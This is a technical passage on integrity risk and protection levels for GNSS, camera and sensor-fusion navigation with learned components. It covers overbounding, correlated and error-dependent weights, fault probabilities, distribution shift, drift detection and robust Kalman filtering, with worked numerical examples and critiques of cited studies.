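Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors*, set out the usual definitions of an overbound in terms of cumulative distribution functions. F(x) is the probability that the error is at most x. The oldest definition requires:

F_bound(x) ≥ F_true(x) wherever F_true(x) ≤ ½, and F_bound(x) ≤ F_true(x) elsewhere.

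The position error is a weighted sum of many measurement errors, so the overbound must remain valid after the errors are added. Bounding the tail of each error does not guarantee this. Suppose an error is equally likely to be +1 m or −1 m. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 m overstates the probability of exceeding any limit above 1 m, because the true error never exceeds 1 m. But the sum of two such independent errors is +2 m or −2 m half the time, while the Gaussian calculation gives a probability of only 0.7% that the sum exceeds 1.9 m in magnitude.

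The definition above excludes this example because the Gaussian gives too little probability to errors just below 1 m. DeCleene proved in 2000 that the bound still holds when independent errors are added, if both distributions are symmetric around zero and have a single peak. Real satellite errors often have a bias or several peaks. A paired overbound handles them with two Gaussians, one shifted left and one shifted right, whose cumulative distribution functions lie entirely above and below the true one. The protection level includes the shift as a bias.

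Heavy tails make Gaussian overbounds conservative. Suppose an error has a standard deviation of 1 m in 99% of cases and 3 m in the rest. Its overall standard deviation is 1.04 m, but a Gaussian needs a standard deviation of 2.49 m to cover its tail down to a probability of 10⁻⁷. Li and colleagues tighten the bound by using a Cauchy distribution, which has a narrow peak, for typical errors and a Gaussian for the tails. They prove that the combined bound also still holds when errors are added. Compared with a single Gaussian, it reduced the average vertical protection level by 15% for simulated symmetric errors. For real errors with a bias, the reduction was 21% compared with an earlier heavy-tailed overbound and 47% compared with a two-step Gaussian method.

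Every overbound still requires extrapolation. A sample of 100,000 independent errors provides almost no information about the distribution at tail probabilities below 10⁻⁵. Between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷, the bound holds only if the real tail falls off at least as fast as the assumed one.

#### Errors that persist over time

The proofs for sums assume that the errors are independent, but a filter also combines readings from different times, whose errors may be correlated. Suppose it averages 15 readings, each with a standard deviation of 2 m. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 0.52 m and a noise-only protection level of 2.75 m at 10⁻⁷. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is 1.46 m, and 6% of errors in the average exceed that protection level. This is 600,000 times the allowed rate, even though each reading meets its overbound.

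Correlation also affects how many chances the error has to exceed the bound during an operation. Inside GNSS's *Overview of Overbounding Techniques for Integrity Purposes* describes how engineers choose the multiplier on the standard deviation to allow for this. If the error stays almost constant over a 150-second approach, a multiplier of 5.33 gives a risk of 10⁻⁷. If the error were independent from one second to the next, the multiplier would have to be 6.17, which is only 16% larger. A wrong assumption about the number of chances therefore usually matters much less than a filter covariance that ignores correlation.

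#### Weights that depend on the errors

Adding up overbounds also requires weights that do not depend on the errors being added. The earlier policy that lowers sensor A's weight from 0.8 to 0.27 when the sensors disagree by more than 4 m breaks this condition, even though its bound is exact when either weight is held fixed.

Without faults, the noise-only protection level is 2.38 m at a weight of 0.8 and 3.95 m at 0.27, and the error should exceed each with probability 10⁻⁷. But among the estimates with a weight of 0.27, the error exceeds the protection level with probability 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, 2,600 times the stated risk. These estimates are rare, but they raise the overall risk to 1.9 × 10⁻⁷, almost double the budget.

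A designer can avoid the problem by choosing weights from information unrelated to the current errors, such as the satellites' positions. Signal strength is less safe because reflections affect both the signal and the error. If the weights may be related to the errors, the calculation has to either use their joint distribution or cover every weight the policy might choose, as in the earlier example that limited the weight to between 0.10 and 0.25.

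Screening out suspect measurements has the same effect, since which measurements remain depends on the errors. On Hu and colleagues' main drive, the system removed a satellite at 30 moments, and the horizontal error then never exceeded 76% of the protection level. Although reassuring, 30 correlated moments provide little evidence about a risk of 10⁻⁷.

#### Fault probabilities for a neural network

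Satellite operators have decades of records from which to estimate fault probabilities, but neural networks have no equivalent. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, extend the runway monitor of Valentin and colleagues from detecting faults to bounding the aircraft's position and orientation. Their protection level for each coordinate is:

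PL = g λ + kσ.

As in the satellite methods, g is the steepest slope among the monitored faults. The number λ is the fault size, in units of the monitor's test statistic, that the monitor misses with the permitted probability. The last term covers ordinary noise.

Calculating λ requires the probability that the network misplaces a runway corner. Bruvik and colleagues found no calibrated figure, so they assume that each corner fails independently with the same probability and leave measuring that probability to future work. They also split the risk budget equally between noise and faults because they lack data.

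With four corners and six unknowns, the method can monitor only one faulty corner at a time. If each corner fails with probability p, the probability that two or more fail together is about 6p². This is below 10⁻⁷ only if p is below 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. Showing with 95% confidence that p is this low would take about 23,000 independent corner predictions without a fault, which is feasible.

Independence is harder to defend because a misidentified runway edge, which Bruvik and colleagues list as a possible fault, would probably move two corners at once. If one image in a million contained this error, the unmonitored risk would be ten times a budget of 10⁻⁷. More reference points, such as threshold markings, would let the system monitor several simultaneous faults, but the joint probability of those faults would still need evidence.

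### Looking for failures in the tail

Since the calculation depends on assumptions, the most useful tests concentrate on the errors and faults that could prove them wrong.

#### Extreme-value fits

Extreme-value theory estimates the tail from the largest errors in a sample. For many distributions, the errors above a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(error > x) = P(error > u) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/s)^(−1/ξ).

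The scale s and the shape ξ come from the data. The tail falls off exponentially when ξ is zero and more slowly when ξ is positive.

Small differences in ξ have a large effect when extrapolating far beyond the data. Suppose errors exceed 2 m with probability 10⁻³, and s is 0.3 m. The error exceeded with probability 10⁻⁷ is then 4.8 m if ξ is 0, 6.5 m if ξ is 0.1, and 10.0 m if ξ is 0.2. A sample of 100,000 independent errors would contain about 100 above 2 m. The standard error of ξ would be about 0.1, so the data could not show whether the system meets a 5 m alert limit.

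The fit also assumes that the same mechanism produces moderate and extreme errors. Faults often violate this assumption. In the two-sensor example, a sample without a fault would give a smooth tail that ends long before 8 m, however carefully an engineer fitted it.

Li and colleagues note that an overbound combining a Gaussian centre with a Pareto tail does not meet the symmetry and single-peak conditions, so nobody can prove that it still holds when errors are added together. Engineers can avoid this problem by fitting the position error directly, or its ratio to the protection level. The largest horizontal ratio on Hu and colleagues' main drive was 0.96, which is more informative than the absence of violations.

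#### Fault injection

Adding faults to recorded data tests the whole chain from the sensor input to the alert. Hu and colleagues tested four faults in addition to the opposite errors on two satellites described earlier. Preliminary checks removed a sudden 60 m error in one satellite and sudden 80 m errors in two satellites. An error that grew by 2 m per second reached 73% of the detection threshold. The fourth fault gave several satellites different errors between −80 and +80 m, and the monitor first raised an alert after six seconds. The position error stayed within every valid protection level.

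The six-second delay equals the entire time to alert for LPV-200. It did no harm here because the protection level still covered the error, but with a larger error it would leave the rest of the system no time to react.

Injecting a few faults can show that the software responds correctly to those faults. To show that the system fails in at most one in a thousand faulted cases, engineers need about 3,000 independent cases without a failure. They also have to include the worst faults, which are often moderate in size, like the 6.1 m fault in the two-sensor example. Injecting more faults doesn't show how often real ones occur.

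#### Rare-event simulation

Splitting is an alternative to importance sampling that needs no new noise distribution. The engineer defines increasing error levels. The simulator runs until some cases reach the first level, then starts new random continuations from those cases, and repeats this at each level. The failure probability is the product of the fractions of cases that reach each level from the one before.

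If there are seven levels and one in ten of the cases that reach each level goes on to the next, starting with one in ten reaching the first, the probability of reaching the last is 10⁻⁷. Simulating 1,000 independent continuations per level, or 7,000 runs in total, estimates this probability with a relative standard error of about 25%. Ordinary simulation would need 160 million runs for the same precision. In practice the continuations share earlier history, so the true uncertainty is larger.

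Splitting works well for errors that build up gradually, such as inertial drift in a tunnel. It can miss a sudden fault that turns a small error into a hazardous one without passing through the intermediate levels. Like importance sampling, it estimates the risk in the simulator, so its accuracy depends on how closely the simulator matches the real world.

### Testing a claimed bound

Researchers sometimes bound the integrity risk and then compare the bound with the true position. *A Particle Filtering Framework for Integrity Risk of GNSS-Camera Sensor Fusion*, by Mohanty, Gupta and Gao, is an early example for satellite and camera fusion. Its particle filter represents the vehicle's position as a cloud of 120 possible positions. The method makes ten versions of this cloud with slightly different vehicle motion, averages the share of positions beyond the alert limit, and adds a margin for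 motions it did not sample.

The tests used a 2.3 km drive in Frankfurt, with artificial errors of 100 or 200 m added to two to nine of twelve satellite measurements. The claimed bound was below the true risk in up to 11% of cases with an 8 m alert limit and up to 7% with a 16 m limit, depending on the number and size of the faults. All the failure rates are close to multiples of 1/27, so each test probably contained only about 27 estimates.

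The paper attributes the failures to sudden jumps in risk that ten motion samples did not capture. Its formula for the margin may also have contributed. The formula is an approximation that gives no margin when the sampled risk is zero, which is when an unseen danger matters most. With ten samples and 95% confidence, the exact formula would still give a margin of at least 0.42.

Learned bounds in more recent work still fall short of aviation budgets. *Enhancing Urban GNSS Positioning Reliability via Conservative Satellite Selection Using Unanimous Voting* (2025) uses a satellite only if several machine-learning classifiers agree on it. This raised the share of cases in which the estimated region contained the receiver, but only to 50.7%. Using fewer satellites also left the region larger than desired.

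*Learning Context-conditioned Gaussian Overbounds for Convolution-Based Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) addresses how to learn an overbound that varies with the situation and that engineers can combine with others. This could make protection levels smaller in good conditions. But the evidence must support the bound in every context, and dividing a sample into ten contexts leaves a tenth of the data for each on average.

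In a related task, Bethell, Gerasimou and Calinescu (2026), in *Learning to Navigate Under Imperfect Perception*, use a conformal method to limit how much hazardous ground an image classifier misses, and pass the resulting map to a learned route planner. They report up to six times the hazard coverage of other methods and up to about 50% fewer hazardous violations. Their guarantee applies to the map, so errors in the vehicle's own position need a separate bound. Bruvik and colleagues similarly point out that earlier conformal bounds for camera positioning do not divide a risk budget among faults or connect the result to an alert limit.

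### What certifiers ask of learned components

Certification guidance for machine learning mostly concerns the development process. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to define the conditions in which their component may operate, show that the data cover those conditions, and keep the test data separate from the training data. Applicants must also quantify how well test performance should carry over to new data, and monitor the operating conditions in service. The paper covers supervised and unsupervised learning but not yet reinforcement learning, so there is less guidance for a filter tuned by trial and error than for one trained on labelled recordings. In November 2025, EASA began a public consultation on formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

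SAE and EUROCAE's joint process standard for machine learning in aircraft, ARP6983 / ED-324, was still a draft at the end of 2025. For road vehicles, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It supplements the existing standards on hardware and software faults and on inadequate performance, and calls for a safety argument that covers the data, the training and the monitoring after release. EASA, SAE and EUROCAE may have issued newer texts, so an applicant should check the current edition with each of them.

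The 10⁻⁷ risk figure comes from the operation's safety requirement, and following these processes does not prove that the system meets it. The applicant has to connect the figure to the learned component with an argument about noise, faults and monitors. This favours designs in which a separate calculation produces the protection level, because the applicant can then assume that the policy's settings may be bad and does not have to prove that the network is reliable.

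### A reviewer's checklist

1. Find the exact event and exposure that the budget covers, and whether the limit applies on average or in each observable condition.
2. Ask for the number of independent samples, and for the correlation time behind it. A count of estimates is not enough.
3. Confirm that nobody used the calibration set to train the policy or adjust its thresholds, and that no drive contributed to both sets.
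4. For each overbound, find the smallest probability that the data support, and the proof that the bound survives addition. Check separately how the calculation treats errors that persist over time.
5. Establish whether the weights or the choice of sensors depend on the current readings. If they do, look for the term in the risk calculation that accounts for it.
6. Trace every fault probability to its evidence, and repeat the calculation with a value ten times larger. Look for causes that could make several sensors fail together.
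7. Search for the fault sizes and durations that are hardest to detect, and test those as well as the large ones.
8. Compare the protection level with an independent reference. Saad Saoud and colleagues ask for the share of errors within the bound, the probability that the system declares itself safe when it is not, and the time to alert.
9. Agree in advance which changes require new evidence, such as retraining, a different receiver or a new city.

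## How a change in conditions breaks the bound, and when it shows

A safety case relies on data and assumptions from before the system entered service. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions they describe and those in which the system now operates. It can make a previously valid protection level too small even if nobody has changed the software.

### Kinds of shift

Machine learning researchers classify shifts by the part of the data that changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. This is a covariate shift, in which the inputs change. In a concept shift, the same inputs correspond to different outcomes. One event can cause both, as when a closed bridge sends an autonomous car through a tunnel under the river.

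In sensor fusion, different shifts break different guarantees.

| What changes | Example | What fails | What survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The mix of inputs | More driving between tall buildings | Training constraints and calibrated bounds that hold only on average | Bounds that hold separately in each condition |
| The relation between signal quality and error | A new glass building reflects strong signals | The training constraint, the calibrated bound and the overbound | Monitors that don't use signal quality |
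| Fault rates | An ageing sensor | The training constraint and the protection level, through the assumed fault probabilities | The noise overbound, and the monitor's miss rate for each fault |
| Fault types | A slow drift where engineers expected jumps | The monitor and the protection level | The noise overbound |
| The policy's own behaviour | A retrained policy that uses larger gains | The training constraint, the calibrated bound, and monitors tuned on old innovations | Limits on the settings themselves |

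A change in the mix of inputs can break a bound on average risk even if the risk in each condition stays the same. In the earlier example, a risk of 9 × 10⁻⁶ in bad conditions still met an average budget of 10⁻⁷ because those conditions occurred only 1% of the time. If they occur 5% of the time, the average rises to 4.5 × 10⁻⁷. A system that met the budget separately in each condition would still meet it.

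A change in how signal quality relates to error is harder to notice because the inputs look familiar. For example, a policy that has learned to associate strong signals with small errors would assign a low measurement covariance to a satellite whose strong signal is a reflection.

The risk calculation leaves out new fault types. Its allowance for unmonitored faults covers only known faults that are too rare to monitor. *Jackknife ARAIM* (2025), a satellite monitoring method for simultaneous faults, includes the same allowance. The fault list depends on the kind of navigation. *AMISS*, for example, must account for errors in its magnetic map, and it uses a separate test for each type of fault.

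### Limits that hold for any input

Some guarantees depend only on arithmetic and hold however unusual the input is. For example, non-negative weights that sum to one keep the estimate between the sensor readings, and a run-time filter that clips a covariance keeps it within a given range.

Such limits constrain the settings, but the risk bound derived from them still depends on the old distribution. In the two-sensor example, an output rule kept the weight on sensor A between 0.10 and 0.25, which guaranteed an integrity risk of at most 8.0 × 10⁻⁸. If sensor B's standard deviation rises from 1.0 to 1.5 m, the weight stays in that range, but the same calculation gives a bound of only 2.3 × 10⁻⁴.

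Similarly, when conditions change, a learned estimate stays within its allowed distance of the verified estimate, but the verified estimate's protection level may no longer be valid.

### The two-sensor example after a shift

With a weight of 0.27 on sensor A and no monitor, the system just meets its budget of 10⁻⁷. The table shows what happens if one assumption changes while the weight stays at 0.27.

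| Change | Standard deviation from noise | Integrity risk | Multiple of the budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.74 m | 9.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.97 |
| B's standard deviation rises to 1.1 m | 0.81 m | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 |
| A's fault probability rises to 10⁻³ | 0.74 m | 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.7 |
| B develops 10 m faults with probability 10⁻⁶ | 0.74 m | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 11 |
| B's standard deviation rises to 1.5 m | 1.10 m | 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 77 |

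The risk from a fault is proportional to its probability, so ten times as many faults in A cause ten times the risk. Faults in B matter even at a probability of one in a million, because the policy protects against faults in A by giving B 73% of the weight.

Extra noise has a much larger effect. The probability that a Gaussian error exceeds k standard deviations falls roughly as exp(−k²/2), so a moderate change in k changes the probability by orders of magnitude. After the shift, the 5 m alert limit is 4.5 standard deviations away instead of 6.7, and the fault-free risk rises from 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ to 5.8 × 10⁻⁶. The fault-free hypothesis used almost none of the risk budget before the shift and now accounts for three quarters of the total risk.

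The effect also depends on how far out in the tail the bound lies. The next table shows the effect of the same 49% increase in standard deviation when bounds are set for different probabilities, assuming Gaussian errors without faults.

| Intended probability of exceeding the bound | Actual probability after the shift | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 27% | 2.7 times |
| 1% | 8.3% | 8.3 times |
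| 10⁻³ | 2.7% | 27 times |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,400 times |

A test of the 10% bound would suggest only a modest loss of quality, even though the 10⁻⁷ bound has become nearly useless. Heavier tails are less sensitive to scale. If the errors follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the same increase in scale raises the far-tail probability by a factor of only 3.3, but the bound has to be much larger from the start.

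### How a filter absorbs a bias

More noise makes the readings look different, but a bias can stop being visible because the filter gradually moves its estimate to match the faulty sensor's readings.

Consider a stationary vehicle with one position sensor and a filter with a constant gain K of 0.2. Ignore noise, and suppose the estimate is correct until the sensor suddenly develops a bias b of 5 m. Each update moves the estimate a fifth of the way towards the reading, so after n updates:

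innovation = b(1 − K)ⁿ and error of the estimate = b[1 − (1 − K)ⁿ].

The innovation falls from 5 m to 0.54 m over ten updates because the estimate has shifted by the other 4.46 m. An engineer who looked only at the latest innovation would wrongly conclude that the sensor had recovered.

A gate that rejects innovations above 3 m would stop this fault at the first reading. Without a gate, the innovations are 5, 4, 3.2 and 2.56 m, so a slower detector that requires four in a row above 3 m never raises an alert.

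The gate doesn't help if the bias grows gradually. With growth of r metres per update, the innovation ν follows:

νₙ₊₁ = (1 − K)νₙ + r.

When a sensor's bias grows by r per update, the innovation rises towards r/K, where K is the filter gain, and levels off. With K = 0.2 and a bias that grows by 0.1 m per update, the innovation never exceeds 0.5 m, so the 3 m gate accepts every reading. After about 54 updates the estimate is wrong by 5 m, the alert limit in the two-sensor example. This gate can detect only biases that grow by more than 0.6 m per update.

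Attackers can exploit the same weakness by transmitting false satellite signals, known as spoofing. *Spoofing-Resilient LiDAR-GPS Factor Graph Localization with Chimera Authentication* (2023) describes a slowly growing bias as typically the hardest attack to detect, because it causes no sudden jump to trigger a standard receiver monitor. In its simulated attacks, the bias grew by 0.5 to 2 m per second and reached 50 to 200 m after 100 seconds.

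Panda and Guo (2026), in *Belief-Adaptive Online Autonomy for Quadrotor UAV Navigation under GNSS Degradation*, criticise filters that adjust covariances from innovations for often reacting only after large errors have corrupted the estimate. Their filter maintains a trust value between 0 and 1 for the satellite receiver. They report 80% lower estimation errors and 30% lower tracking errors in ten simulated drone missions.

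Panda and Guo update the trust value from the size of the innovation and how far the estimate moves between steps. Both can stay small while a bias grows slowly. Trusting the receiver less also reduces both, so the position may be wrong even when they are small.

#### Shift caused by the policy

An adaptation policy can change how visible a fault is. If the policy raises the gain from 0.2 to 0.5, the innovation from a sudden 5 m bias falls to 0.63 m after three updates, instead of 2.56 m. A detector tuned on recordings from the old filter would be set for a signal that fades much more slowly.

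The policy's inputs can also depend on its earlier outputs. *WRAP* (Jang, Hakobyan and colleagues, 2026) adds an adaptive module to an existing Kalman filter. The module may use past estimates and innovations, so one bad adjustment can influence the next. Its covariances also affect which readings the filter's gate accepts. A calibration set recorded with one policy may therefore misrepresent the errors under another, even on the same road with the same sensors. Jang and colleagues do not claim that the method rejects gross outliers, and they point out that changing covariances cannot remove a persistent bias.

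### What each test can detect

#### Tests on inputs

The simplest drift tests compare recent inputs, such as signal strengths or image features, with a reference set. One method trains a classifier to tell recent inputs from reference inputs. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the test has found no shift. These tests need no ground truth, so they can run continuously.

Input tests miss any change in the relation between inputs and errors. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a paper on classifiers that may abstain, points out that if the inputs have not changed, comparing their old and new frequencies gives no information for correcting the guarantee. Even with labelled checks, its monitoring detected only 11.3% of small shifts of this kind (2.5% severity) within 2,000 probes. Input tests also raise false alarms, because a new city may look unfamiliar without making the position less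 accurate.

A learned detector may itself stop working in new conditions. *Anticipating the Optimism Gap* (2026) tries to predict how far satellite-interference detectors will fall below their benchmark scores when conditions change. *Robust Statistics vs. Machine Learning vs. Bayesian Inference* (2025) notes that earlier studies had not thoroughly tested learned detectors of faulty satellite readings across different environments.

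#### Tests on innovations

A gate checks one innovation at a time. Averaging many innovations can reveal a smaller bias, but takes longer. Suppose the innovations are independent with a standard deviation of 1 m, as they could be in a correctly tuned filter. The average of N innovations then has a standard deviation of 1/√N m, and a growing bias shifts that average by about r/K. The shift reaches three standard deviations when N = (3K/r)².

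With a gain of 0.2 and a bias that grows by 0.1 m per update, detection takes 36 updates, by which time the bias is 3.6 m. If the bias grows ten times more slowly, detection takes 3,600 updates and the bias reaches 36 m. Slower faults therefore grow larger before this test detects them.

Detection delays in published tests are also long. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) describes an earlier method that accumulated faults over a time window and took 15 seconds to detect a drift of 5 m per second, by which time the false position had moved 75 m. Another test, which used low-cost inertial sensors, took three minutes. For ships, *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection* (2022) simulates an error that grows by 20 m per minute.

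The cause of a large innovation cannot be determined from its size alone. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, reports that innovations also grew where satellite signals were weak or reflected. A threshold high enough to avoid constant alerts in a city lets an attacker introduce larger errors without triggering an alert.

#### Comparisons between sensors

Comparing sensors directly avoids the absorbed bias if neither reading has passed through a filter that uses the other. In the two-sensor example, when B's noise rises to 1.5 m, the standard deviation of the difference increases from 1.12 to 1.58 m. A monitor with a 4.35 m threshold then raises false alerts about 60 times as often, and this increase is a sign of a shift.

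A test on the average squared difference is more sensitive. With a false-alarm probability of 10⁻³, it would detect this change 97% of the time from 100 independent comparisons. If errors 100 seconds apart are independent, collecting those comparisons takes nearly three hours. Detecting a rise to only 1.1 m at three standard errors takes about 700 comparisons, or 19 hours, even though that rise more than doubles the integrity risk.

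An error common to both sensors leaves the difference between their readings unchanged. If A and B both shift by 5 m, the estimate shifts by 5 m and the test detects nothing. Inertial sensors complement a satellite receiver well because spoofing doesn't affect them. But their estimates drift, so over several minutes it becomes hard to tell a slow satellite error from inertial drift.

#### Delayed ground truth

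The system can also compare stored estimates with a more accurate reference that becomes available later, such as a surveyed marker or a position computed after the drive. This is the only one of these tests that measures the error directly, so it can reveal a change in how signal quality relates to error, or a bias shared by all sensors.

Failures are too rare to count, so the test should use a bound that errors exceed more often. If a bound is set so that 1% of errors exceed it, that rate rises to 8.3% when B's noise is 1.5 m. An alarm triggered by five or more exceedances in 100 independent cases would detect this change 93% of the time, with a false-alarm probability of 0.3%.

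The reference may be missing where it matters most. For example, a check based on the accurate satellite fixes that *RL-AKF* uses would provide little information about performance in narrow streets or tunnels.

### From an alarm to a decision

An operator cannot tell from a drift alarm alone what to do. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) proposes Drift2Act, which uses a few delayed labels, each the correct answer for one case, to decide whether a classifier may continue operating. In navigation, a label would be the true position, which would show whether the error had exceeded its bound.

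At each step, Drift2Act compares the latest 256 inputs with 2,048 reference inputs. It also tracks the model's confidence and, when labels arrive, whether that confidence matches its accuracy. It uses these signals to estimate the probabilities of four states: no drift, changed inputs, a changed relation between inputs and answers, and drift in one subgroup. The estimates help it choose an action, but they are not enough on their own to allow the system to continue.

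That permission depends on a risk certificate. The controller selects n cases at random from a window of 1,024 and obtains their labels. With R̂ as the share of errors among them, the basic form of the upper bound is:

U = R̂ + √[ln(π²n² / 6δ) / 2n].

Here δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. The formula remains valid even if the controller uses the results so far to decide how many more labels to request. To cover every step of a long operation, the full method divides δ among the steps, which makes the bound larger.

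If U is at or below the limit τ, the controller chooses among doing nothing, recalibrating, adapting the model to recent inputs, and requesting more labels. If U is above τ, the controller hands over to a fallback, such as a human reviewer, and schedules either retraining or a return to an earlier model. The experiments used τ = 0.20, δ = 0.05, a 50-step delay for each label, and 3,000 labels in total.

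Lamaakal and colleagues tested the controller on tissue images from different hospitals, on pictures of objects in different styles, and on small photographs with artificial changes. A violation is a step at which the risk exceeds τ, and recovery time is the number of steps until the risk first returns to τ or below.

| Method | Violations, tissue | Violations, objects | Violations, artificial | Recovery time, tissue | Cost, tissue |
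| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm only | 46 | 63 | 52 | 210 | 3.2 |
| Constant adaptation | 3 | 6 | 4 | 74 | 58.0 |
| Scheduled retraining | 9 | 14 | 10 | 96 | 41.5 |
| Abstaining when uncertain | 14 | 27 | 19 | 160 | 9.8 |
| Drift2Act without certificate | 7 | 11 | 8 | 98 | 18.7 |
| Drift2Act | 0 | 1 | 0 | 62 | 24.6 |

In a separate test on the tissue images, keeping the certificate but not forcing a handover led to 6 violations, so most of the benefit seems to come from acting on the bound. With only 1,000 labels in total, the full method had 2 violations and a recovery time of 86 steps. With the label delay doubled to 100 steps, it had 1 violation and a recovery time of 78 steps.

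These results conflict with the paper's definitions. If recovery takes 62 steps, the risk was above the limit throughout, so there should be at least 62 violations, but the paper reports zero. The total cost of 58 for constant adaptation is also inconsistent. At 1 unit per step, it implies a run of only 58 steps, which is shorter than the reported recovery time.

The controller requests at most 64 labels at a time. If each bound uses one request, U is at least 0.30 even when every answer is correct, so the controller would never permit normal operation at a limit of 0.20. With the basic formula, reaching that limit takes 173 labels without an error. The experiments may have used more labels per bound or a different formula, but the reported figures are weak evidence until someone reproduces them.

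#### Are there enough labels for an integrity requirement?

At a limit of 10⁻⁷, the basic formula would require about 4 × 10¹⁵ labels without an error. That formula is very loose for rare events, but even the 3/n rule requires the 95 years of failure-free operation calculated earlier. Conditions would change many times before the certificate was ready.

The certificate also bounds the share of errors in a window of past cases, not the risk of the next case. In a window of 1,024 cases, the share of errors is either zero or at least about 10⁻³, so certifying a share below 10⁻⁷ would require checking every case. Labels that arrive after the drive also come too late to meet a 6-second time to alert.

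The guarantee also requires labels from randomly chosen cases. Lamaakal and colleagues call this requirement their main limitation and suggest reserving some labels for random checks. In navigation, an operator would need a reference that also works in difficult places, at least on a sample of drives.

A certificate could still require checking a more frequent event, such as errors above the 1% bound, and withdrawing the system when they become too common. This would catch the increase in B's noise, but not the increase in A's faults. If A's fault probability rises tenfold, the integrity risk rises to almost ten times the budget, but the share of errors above the 1% bound rises only to about 1.08%. Distinguishing that from 1% takes well over 100,000 independent labels.

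## Methods for keeping a bound when conditions change

Ground-truth positions arrive too slowly to recertify a small risk after every change, so designers have to build in protection beforehand. The available methods differ mainly in their assumptions. Some assume that the exact form or maximum size of the change is known, and others assume that the system's errors can be observed soon after they occur.

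### A worst case near the stated noise

A distributionally robust filter does not trust its stated noise distribution exactly. It defines an ambiguity set of distributions near the stated one and chooses the gain that gives the smallest error under the worst of them. "Near" often means a small Wasserstein distance:

W₂(P, Q) = min √E[(X − Y)²].

Here X follows distribution P, Y follows distribution Q, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing them. The distance is the root-mean-square distance that probability has to move to turn P into Q. Two Gaussians with the same mean and standard deviations of 0.5 m and 0.7 m are 0.2 m apart. If Q is P with a share p of its probability moved by d metres, the distance between them is at most d√p.

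Jang and colleagues use this distance in WRAP. Each update has four steps.

1. An adapter supplies a mean and a covariance for the process noise and for the measurement noise. It uses only information from before the current innovation.
2. The filter makes its prediction, and its usual gate accepts or rejects the reading.
3. If the gate accepts the reading, a robust step searches all process and measurement covariances within set distances (radii) of the adapter's values. It picks the pair that makes the variance of the updated estimate largest, and keeps the adapter's means.
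4. The filter computes its gain from that pair.

In one dimension, the robust step raises each standard deviation by its radius. In several dimensions, the radius limits the total change, so the step adds variance in the directions where it does the most harm. The restriction in step 1 prevents the current noise from affecting the adapter's choice, although the gate still depends on the current reading.

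#### Results indoors and outdoors

In the indoor test, small drones located themselves with ultra-wideband radio and inertial sensors while moving obstacles sometimes blocked the radio signals. On 18 flights left out of the adapter's training, the adapter reduced the mean position error by 19.8% alone and by 27.4% with the robust step. Jang and colleagues chose the radii for each group of flights using the other two groups, so these flights are not a fully independent test set.

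A version that inflated every covariance equally in all directions achieved 19.5%, no better than the adapter alone. The robust step's benefit therefore came from where it added uncertainty.

Although the average does not show it, the adapter made the estimate worse for one arrangement of the radio anchors. The table gives the root-mean-square position error in metres.

| Anchor arrangement | Original filter | Robust step only | Adapter only | Both |
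| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.116 | 0.115 | 0.071 | 0.065 |
| 2 | 0.107 | 0.106 | 0.069 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 0.211 | 0.178 | 0.224 | 0.209 |
| 4 | 0.487 | 0.487 | 0.375 | 0.327 |

In arrangement 3, the original filter's errors were mostly scatter, so the adapter had little bias to correct. The robust step alone did best, and adding the adapter removed almost all of the robust step's benefit. Jang and colleagues identified this pattern afterwards from the true positions. A system in operation would not have those positions, so it could not use the same method to decide when to switch the adapter off.

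The outdoor study combined satellite and inertial data from a ground robot. It used the same six sequences for training and evaluation, so it illustrates how the method works but gives little evidence of how well it works in new conditions. The adapter reduced the horizontal error of 1.85 m by 16.1%, or by 15.7% with the robust step added.

Two consistency statistics from this study are more informative about integrity. Both should average 3 for a three-dimensional position. For the original filter, the normalised squared innovation was 0.13 and the normalised squared error was 22.7. The innovations were much smaller than the filter predicted and the position errors were much larger, as happens when a filter absorbs a bias. About 94% of the squared error came from offsets that lasted through whole 30-second windows.

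A value of 22.7 means that errors were about 2.75 times as large as stated. Gaussian errors on that scale would exceed a bound of 5.33 stated standard deviations about 5% of the time, rather than the intended once in ten million. The robust step alone reduced the statistic to 4.0, the best result of any version. By the same calculation, the error would still exceed the bound with probability 4 × 10⁻⁶, forty times a budget of 10⁻⁷.

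The robust step was most useful with adapters that learn only from innovations. Because the innovations were small, two classical methods of this kind estimated the satellite receiver's standard deviation at about a tenth of the reported value. Their position errors were 38.6% and 24.0% larger than the original filter's, but 3.0% and 7.1% smaller than the original filter's once the robust step was added. The step requires little computation, taking 0.05 ms per update indoors and 2.92 ms outdoors on a small embedded computer.

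#### Why this is not an integrity bound

Every distribution in WRAP's ambiguity set has the adapter's mean. If the adapter estimates zero bias for a receiver whose readings are 5 m off, no distribution in the set includes the bias. A more cautious gain would only slow the estimate's drift towards the wrong position.

The robust step also minimises mean squared error, which rare faults barely affect. Suppose sensor A in the two-sensor example has 10 m faults with probability 10⁻⁴, half in each direction so the mean stays at zero. A radius of 0.1 m is large enough to include this distribution, because 10 × √10⁻⁴ = 0.1. With that radius for both sensors, the worst-case standard deviations are 0.6 m and 1.1 m, and the weight on A falls only from 0.80 to 0.77. The integrity risk remains 10⁻⁴, even though the ambiguity set includes the fault.

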